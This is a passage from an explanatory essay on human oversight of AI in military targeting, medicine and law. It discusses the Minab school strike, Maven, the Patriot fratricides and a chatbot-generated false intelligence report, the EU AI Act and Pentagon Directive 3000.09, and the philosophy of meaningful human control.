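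The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times but never updated its entry, and the images they used were seven years old.

The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and religious sites, which might have protected the school. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the lists were known to be out of date. He said the office had to stop updating them when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

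People also review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. If something looks odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting or an image comparison for Minab.

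Commanders then approved the strike. CNN's sources say that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The school building was itself a target, and was not hit by a missile that missed the base next door. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post the school was on a US target list.

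### Where the accounts place the failure

News reports blame different people and systems for the strike. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that outdated data fed into Maven probably caused it. The table pairs each account with a change that could have prevented the strike.

| What went wrong | Source | Change that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | CNN's sources, in Cohen and The New Arab | Block approval until someone re-checks the site |
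| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Los Angeles Times, in The Decoder | Attach analysts' notes to the target's entry automatically |
| Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Former officers and others, in Albergotti | Compare images and search public maps for every target |
| Maven worked from outdated data | Keating | Re-check the evidence before recommending a target, and show its date |
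| Nobody kept the no-strike lists current | Wes Bryant, in Associated Press | Restore the staff who update them |

Most of these failures could have happened together. The accounts conflict mainly over what the final reviewers knew. Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. CNN's sources said in July that commanders had been warned that the information was outdated. Commanders could not have learned from such a warning that the building was a school, but it would have been a good reason to check a recent image. CNN's account is later and more specific, though both rest largely on anonymous sources, who may have reasons to shift blame.

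If CNN's sources are right, the commanders could see that the data were unreliable and had the authority to stop the strike, so a clearer display alone would probably not have saved the school. The warnings resembled AI Consult's red alerts, which a clinician could acknowledge without changing anything. And if hundreds of entries carried the same warning, commanders could not have used it to tell which entries were dangerous.

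A stricter system would remove any target without a recent image from the list until someone checked it. A warning alone would leave the site on the list if everyone was too busy to act. Commanders starting a war would dislike losing hundreds of valid targets and would probably want a way to waive the rule. The software could require a named officer to do this one target at a time, with a written reason. That would take long enough to discourage careless waivers and would leave a record of who made the decision.

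A different remedy is needed for the 2019 note, because even a careful commander could not have found it in the official database. Showing the date of each piece of evidence on the screen would have helped only if the display also drew on the tool that held the note. A display limited to the official database would have shown only an old date. Staff may also assume that a program sophisticated enough to rank targets has checked how old its information is.

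### Did AI make the error more likely?

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015. The other killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, in 2021 after the US misidentified its target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Officials who spoke to the New York Times also thought human error was more likely than a fault in new technology.

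They are probably right about the origin of the mistake. The wrong entry was in the database before Maven existed, and people had several chances to correct it. But Maven can cause more such mistakes to end in a strike. Suppose one entry in 500 is really a civilian site. A military that strikes 50 targets a day would hit one of these sites about every ten days, so it would have some time after the first to discover the problem before hitting another. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit two on the first day.

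Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, made a similar point in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He said that software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations that a design flaw can easily have outsized effects. He also thought mistakes were inevitable because there was so little time to review each target.

### How much review the pace allowed

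Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. For targets chosen in advance, this depends largely on how many people check them. If checking each target against a recent image and a public map takes half an hour, a thousand targets take 500 hours. About 31 people working eight hours a day could finish in the two days before a war. After that, checking the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day would require just over 20 people.

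Half an hour may be too little time to review a complicated site, and some of the work calls for experienced analysts. Shanahan said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. But a force able to launch a thousand strikes in a day could have found a few dozen more reviewers. The commanders could also have struck the best-verified targets first and left the older entries for later. Waiting was unlikely to lose them a fixed target such as a school building beside a base that had stood there for years.

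Moving targets are harder to check because a vehicle may leave before anyone finishes. The military cannot prepare for each one, but it can decide in advance how certain an identification must be and which sites need a second opinion.

### The inquiry and the changes since

After a notable strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its intended target. In the third, analysts examine all the available intelligence to work out what happened. According to Cohen, staff finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it.

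The investigating officer submitted an initial report to CENTCOM in April. CENTCOM then let only a handful of officers see it, although interviews with the people involved could have helped commanders who were still approving strikes in Iran. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and give details.

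In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the findings to be published before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell which of the anonymous accounts is right or whether anyone has been held accountable for the strike.

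Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir has upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This addresses the right problem, but its value depends on which sources the software checks. If it rereads only the official database, it will find the same old entry and confirm it. To have identified the school, it would have needed newer images, public maps or the tool that held the analyst's note.

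The Pentagon has also announced a programme to use more AI agents, which some targeting experts hope will help to connect its separate systems. In March, while the investigation was under way, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", which is meant to secure long-term funding, according to Hudson. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

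### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, and both crew members died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot also died. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

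A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them, and they received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. Their battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture from other units. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with too little on spotting false alarms. The US Defense Science Board later concluded that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system's software.

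Bainbridge's rule that a failure developing within seconds needs an automatic response helps little here, because the automatic part was what failed. Hesitating could also have killed the crew if the missile had been real. Most of the useful changes had to come before the engagement. For example, the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much narrower. Narrower criteria might have prevented the false alarm, and a data link to other radars would have given the crew a way to check it.

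### A false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent false alarm began with a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that a US intelligence report in the spring of 2026 wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells CNN's account of how this happened.

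An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the answer into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at it more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

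The commanders saw a conclusion in a familiar format and could not tell that a chatbot had produced it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. If the chatbot's statements had been labeled, reviewers would have known which ones to check. A link from the claim about nuclear components to the line of the manifest behind it would have let them see what cargo was listed.

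The officials had more time than the Patriot crews because a cargo ship is slow, and they stopped the operation even after aircraft had taken off. But the check came late and seems to have depended on somebody deciding to look more closely. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. If a rule had required someone other than the author to open the original evidence before forces moved, the check would not have depended on anyone becoming suspicious.

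Speed was a hard limit on control in only one of the three cases, that of the Patriot crew, who had about a minute. The officers preparing to board the ship had at least long enough to organise an operation, and the military had seven years to act on the analyst's note about Minab.

### Whether AI could have caught the mistake

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. Software can compare satellite images and search public sources for far more sites than analysts can. The school was not hard to find, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person.

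This argument is persuasive for Minab in particular, because the evidence already existed and a check only had to find it. Maven's record at recognising objects is a weaker guide. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are old for AI, and looking up an address on a map is a different task from recognising a camouflaged vehicle.

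Even a check that makes many mistakes could help. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are actually civilian sites, and that the software flags 4 of them but also flags 5% of the valid targets by mistake. Reviewers would receive about 54 warnings, 4 of them correct. At half an hour each, examining them would take 27 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. But about 50 of the 54 warnings would be false alarms, which could cause alert fatigue, and reviewers might neglect the 946 targets without a warning, including the fifth civilian site.

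Maven's early history gives reason to doubt that the military would use AI mainly to be cautious. In an analysis for Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after US forces began using Maven there in December 2017, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Maven's integration lead at the time described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Iraq.

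That increase does not show that Maven caused the harm. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the US then carried out more of them. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified. According to Airwars, the US did not publicly link Maven to individual strikes until February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Researchers can therefore compare the periods before and after Maven arrived, but not strikes with and without it. The finding is still evidence against the claim that AI makes targeting safer for civilians simply because it is more capable.

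Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, though this did not establish who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and took the right arm of a third. The survivor told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

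Albergotti wants the military to use the software to find reasons not to attack, whereas in Syria it was used to find targets. The same image recognition can do either job, but success at finding vehicles is no evidence that it can recognise a school. The military could test a safety check before using it by mixing known schools and hospitals into a list of real targets and counting how many the software flags. It would then need to compare the software's warnings with what each missile hit. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Four months after the Minab strike, the intelligence review that normally does this had not begun.

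## Laws that require human control: the EU AI Act and Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Two of the best-known texts on human control of AI do not apply to software like Maven. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will govern much of the medical and judicial AI in Europe, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes. The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover the software that helps staff decide what to hit.

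### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a hospital or court that uses it. The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026). The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to put in place, or both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

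The article then lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table applies them to the invented sepsis agent.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | Know that the agent overlooks weak hearts, and notice if its alerts stop |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis |
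| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% risk or only a high rank |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Prescribe a different antibiotic |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt | Stop the fluids without switching off the patient's monitor |

These clauses largely overlap with coactive design. An overseer needs observability for (a) and (c), and directability for (d) and (e). Knowing a system's limitations also helps the overseer predict its mistakes. But none of the clauses mentions time. A doctor who can cancel a drug order only after the nurse has given the drug formally has an override, but a regulator could reasonably say that this is not effective oversight.

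Clause (b), on awareness of automation bias, requires the least. A doctor can be aware of this bias without knowing which answer to doubt. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had been trained in using AI, but planted errors still affected them.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Article 14 has no such rule for a diagnosis or a draft judgment, though Judge Wingate's chambers adopted a similar one, requiring a second clerk to review each draft.

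### Instructions, records, staff and explanations

An overseer can only understand a system's limits if somebody has described them. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the oversight measures. A system can perform well in the provider's tests and badly in a particular hospital, so hospitals would need to compare the stated accuracy with their own results. That comparison might have revealed that the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases.

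Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It does not list what each record must contain, except for remote identification systems, so it does not plainly require a system to log who saw an alert or why they rejected it. Investigators in Nairobi lacked this information after the infant with low oxygen died. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more.

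Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The original 2021 proposal required less, according to the website *EU AI Act human oversight*. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check the output, but the Act does not specify this. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Schlicker and colleagues wanted hospitals to be responsible for finding failures, and these duties give them some of that responsibility.

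Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes judicial tools but not most medical devices. Under this law, a defendant could therefore demand an explanation, but a patient usually could not. The deployer has to explain the decision, not the model's internal workings, so a court could give an accurate explanation even if nobody knew why the model had produced its output.

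### Which systems count, and when

Medical software usually becomes high-risk through product law. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device rules require an outside body to assess it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment, so AI Consult, which Kenya's regulator considered outside its remit, would probably be high-risk in Europe. Annex III separately lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk.

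Annex III also lists AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative software, such as software that removes names from judgments, is not covered. A tool sold to courts for drafting legal reasoning would normally be covered. A general chatbot might not be, because the classification depends on the purpose its provider intended. Article 14 would do little to prevent an intern from secretly using one.

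Risk scores for defendants also fall under Annex III, but a simple points table like the PSA may not count as AI under the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Researchers derived the PSA's weights from data, but the software only adds up points, so lawyers could argue either way.

The EU AI Act exempts defence and national security systems only if organisations supply or use them exclusively for those purposes. A company that sold the same diagnostic software to an army and to civilian hospitals would still have to comply with the Act when supplying the hospitals.

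Courts and hospitals do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The original deadlines were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which covers courts' research tools, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, which the National Law Review notes include medical devices.

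Under the AI Act's 2024 text, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The 2026 amendments created a way to ease the rules for particular sectors, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so the requirements for medical devices could still change.

### Standards for testing oversight

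Article 14 does not specify how well an overseer must understand a system or what share of its errors they must catch. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and a provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on this work, and their draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency.

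The standards were late, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. Without a recognised standard, a provider has to interpret Article 14 on its own or use guides such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

A standard could still be too easy to meet. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist might confirm that a screen has a stop button and that the manual mentions automation bias. In an experiment, researchers would give doctors cases the system got wrong and count how many errors the doctors caught.

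The two methods could give opposite results for the same system. A checklist could count the heatmaps in Jabbour's study as a tool for interpreting the output, even though the heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The Pentagon's directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets by itself, but it attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

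The directive requires human judgment, not manual control, so nobody has to approve each engagement. According to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), this means human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander could switch on a ship's missile defences for one hour in one stretch of sea and let them fire without further approval. If the crew could still stop the system, they would be "on the loop" but not "in the loop".

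A commander could not approve every shot against a large missile attack. But a commander who authorizes shots in advance has to foresee what the weapon will encounter. The designers and commanders of the Patriot missile defense system did not foresee that its broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles would match a British Tornado jet.

The directive relies on limits and reviews instead of requiring approval for each attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the weapon's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

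Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles without targeting people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

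The key word, "appropriate", has no clear definition, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out. The government has defended this flexibility by arguing that a missile defence system and a drone that hunts vehicles need different kinds of supervision. They do, but an officer cannot learn from the word how much either one needs.

### Software that helps to choose targets

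Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. It may cover the missile that hit the school in Minab, but not the planning software used beforehand. A semi-autonomous missile meets the directive's definition if an operator selected the target, even if the operator relied entirely on a bad recommendation.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the whole software chain that leads to a strike should be treated as a weapon system. There is a good case for this, because an officer who approves a recommended target in seconds may exercise less judgment than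 a commander who spends a day setting limits for an autonomous defence system, yet only the defence system falls under the directive.

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. He also told the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news agency report based on the Washington Post's coverage.

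The report also describes UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that month, where US and Russian diplomats pushed on the last day to delete several safeguards from the negotiating text. One required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and another required people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. The 2023 directive contains similar provisions, so the proposed deletions may indicate what the administration wants to remove from it. However, a negotiating position is weak evidence of what the final revised directive will contain.

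By contrast, a Senate committee's draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Systems would have to let operators intervene, provide adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. Such records could help investigators work out why a system had selected a school as a target.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the UK does not require a person to approve each attack either. The ministry's internal rules on dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), apply to AI throughout defence, including decision-support software and weapons.

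### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and shifting blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

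Both texts are open to the objection that an organization could comply without people having effective control of the system. Under the AI Act, a provider could supply a good manual and a stop button, and a hospital could assign a trained doctor with full authority to override the system. If the doctor still accepted most of the system's errors, the hospital could say it had complied. One expert raised a similar objection to plans to put the directive into law, telling Small Wars Journal (2026) that without accountability mechanisms the plans might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

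Human oversight works in some settings and fails in others, so it makes sense to require evidence for each system before anyone relies on it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that such oversight works. The commissioners' overrides in Dane County, for example, seem to have spared some people unnecessary bail.

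Green proposed much the same remedy. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people could oversee it as planned. The public could then review the agency's case. If the evidence showed that people could not oversee the algorithm as planned, the agency could no longer cite oversight as a reason for adopting it.

A useful test would involve the doctors, clerks or officers who will use the system, under their normal workload and time limits. Researchers would include errors of the kind the system really makes, then count the errors people caught and the correct outputs they rejected. The test would also need a pass mark, or a provider could publish a poor result and sell the system anyway.

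This would take many cases. If overseers caught 15 of 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 33% to 67%. With 150 of 300, the range would narrow to about 44% to 56%, assuming each error was an independent test. People may also be more alert in a test than after months of good advice, so a regulator would need to repeat the test once the system was in use. For a judge's sentence, which has no agreed right answer, a test could measure only checkable mistakes such as false quotations.

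Neither text contains this duty in full. Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention trials with users. Article 9 requires providers to test that their systems meet the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14, but tests in real-world conditions are optional. A provider could argue that inspecting the screen and the manual is enough. The technical standard could close this gap by requiring a user trial. Many makers of medical devices already run usability tests with representative users under the international standard IEC 62366-1, though these tests focus more on mistakes in operating a device than on misplaced trust in its advice.

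The Pentagon's directive comes closer for weapons because it requires realistic operational testing, which US law defines as field testing to find out whether typical military users could use a weapon effectively in combat. Testers could show crews false identifications and count how many they rejected, but the directive does not specifically require this.

Any such duty would also need people to enforce it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees its use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

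## Who answers for the decision: the proposal of meaningful human control

Legally requiring someone to oversee a machine does not by itself make it fair to blame that person for the machine's mistakes. Philosophers have debated for two decades when such blame is fair. They worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms, and that the wrong person is blamed for others.

### The responsibility gap

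In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The maker or operator of a machine normally answers for what it does because they can foresee and control its behaviour, but a learning machine may do something neither could have predicted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his argument, the less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

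Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow could not find anyone to charge when a machine did it.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they might have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they did not anticipate. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate for blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. But if the aircraft really chooses its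 own targets, the officer would take the blame for a choice they did not control. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and Sparrow doubted that any machine ever would.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He thought that the families of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons if nobody can answer for what they do.

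Sparrow's argument concerns machines far more independent than a risk score or a drafting tool. He thought that the weapons of 2007 were like any other long-range weapon that might go astray. But he also saw a version of the problem when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot should answer for the mistake. The Patriot crews in Iraq were in much the same position.

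### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, protecting the system instead of the person. John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

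An operator in this position may still have made a mistake, but it is unjust that they take more of the blame than their control over the system warrants.

According to Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, militaries tend to attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whose institution puts them in situations where they cannot decide well, for example by surrounding them with AI assessments that push them to comply. She expects society to punish these operators while the people who built and deployed the system largely go unpunished.

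In Devitt's view, a person deserves blame only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Being badly informed is an excuse unless the person caused their own ignorance. The dispute over Minab is partly about this point, because commanders who bypassed warnings about old data would have a much weaker excuse than commanders who never saw such warnings.

### Tracking and tracing

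Campaigners and diplomats first called for "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. They wanted people to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so to remain responsible for them. The idea won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn it into conditions designers could use. They argued that putting a person in the loop is not enough, since that person's job might be to press a button whenever a light comes on.

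Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. In this theory, a responsible person can recognise strong reasons to act differently and respond to them, which a severe phobia might prevent. The way they reach a decision must also be their own, which rules out brainwashing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the way people make decisions, and set two conditions for keeping it under meaningful human control.

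**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A system can give correct answers and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Checking for tracking therefore means asking what the system would do if the facts were different. The system does not have to be perfect, but people must decide how reliable it needs to be for its purpose.

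**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

That person need not be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and later cannot override the system, the pilot is responsible because of the skipped check. If the pilot checked properly but an engineer had done poor work, the engineer may be responsible. Designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

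Under these conditions, a commander who understands a weapon and carefully limits where it can fire may have meaningful control without approving each shot. The conditions do not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly attacks with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war still has meaningful control of it, and is guilty of the unlawful attack.

### A hospital waiting list

Suppose that 400 people are waiting for heart valve surgery at a hospital. Its policy is to treat the most urgent cases first and, among equally urgent cases, whoever has waited longest. An agent reads the patients' records every weekend and proposes a new order. On Monday morning a surgeon has ten minutes to review about 60 changes, or ten seconds for each, and she presses "approve".

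The developer trained the agent to predict which patients would soon need emergency care. Its predictions came to depend heavily on how often patients phoned the hospital, which works fairly well because people who feel worse tend to phone more. One 71-year-old woman is hard of hearing and never phones. Although a nurse has recorded that her breathlessness has worsened from mild to severe, the agent moves her from 12th place to 90th, and she dies before her operation.

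The agent fails the tracking condition because it responds to phone calls, whereas the hospital's policy is about urgency. The hospital could have found this out before using the agent by testing it on 100 old records. Staff could have changed the breathlessness in each record from mild to severe and left everything else alone, which should have moved most of the patients up the list. They could also have changed only the number of phone calls, which should have moved nobody.

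The tracing condition depends on what the people around the agent knew and what they thought their jobs were.

| Person | Understands how the agent ranks patients? | Accepts responsibility for the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineer | Yes, knows that phone calls count heavily | No, assumes that a surgeon checks every change |
| The surgeon | No, thinks that the agent measures urgency | Yes, approves the list in her own name |
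| The manager who bought the agent | No, saw only a demonstration | No, considers the list a medical matter |

The engineer has the knowledge and the surgeon accepts the responsibility, but nobody has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with weapons, whose programmers may know their limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapons. They conclude that this is arguably a responsibility gap. The hospital's records would show that the surgeon approved the list, but not that she misunderstood it. Because hers is the only name on the list, she could easily become the moral crumple zone.

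Slightly different facts would change the answer. If the surgeon had skipped a training session that explained the role of phone calls, her responsibility would trace back to that choice. If the engineer had explained the problem to the manager, and the manager had bought the agent anyway, knowing he would have to answer for the purchase, responsibility would trace back to the manager.

### Is the proposal too vague?

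Critics can fairly ask whose reasons the agent should track. A surgeon might want to prioritize the patients most likely to benefit, while the hospital's policy prioritizes the most urgent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about such values will also disagree about whether a system meets the tracking condition. The relevant reasons might even be lawmakers' rather than the operator's. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the discussion so that designers could apply the idea more easily.

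This flexibility is reasonable because a hospital and an army need different rules. But somebody has to write the rules down before testing the agent. Otherwise, its developer can always claim that it tracked some reason or other. In the waiting-list case, the hospital's policy was specific enough to show that the agent was wrong.

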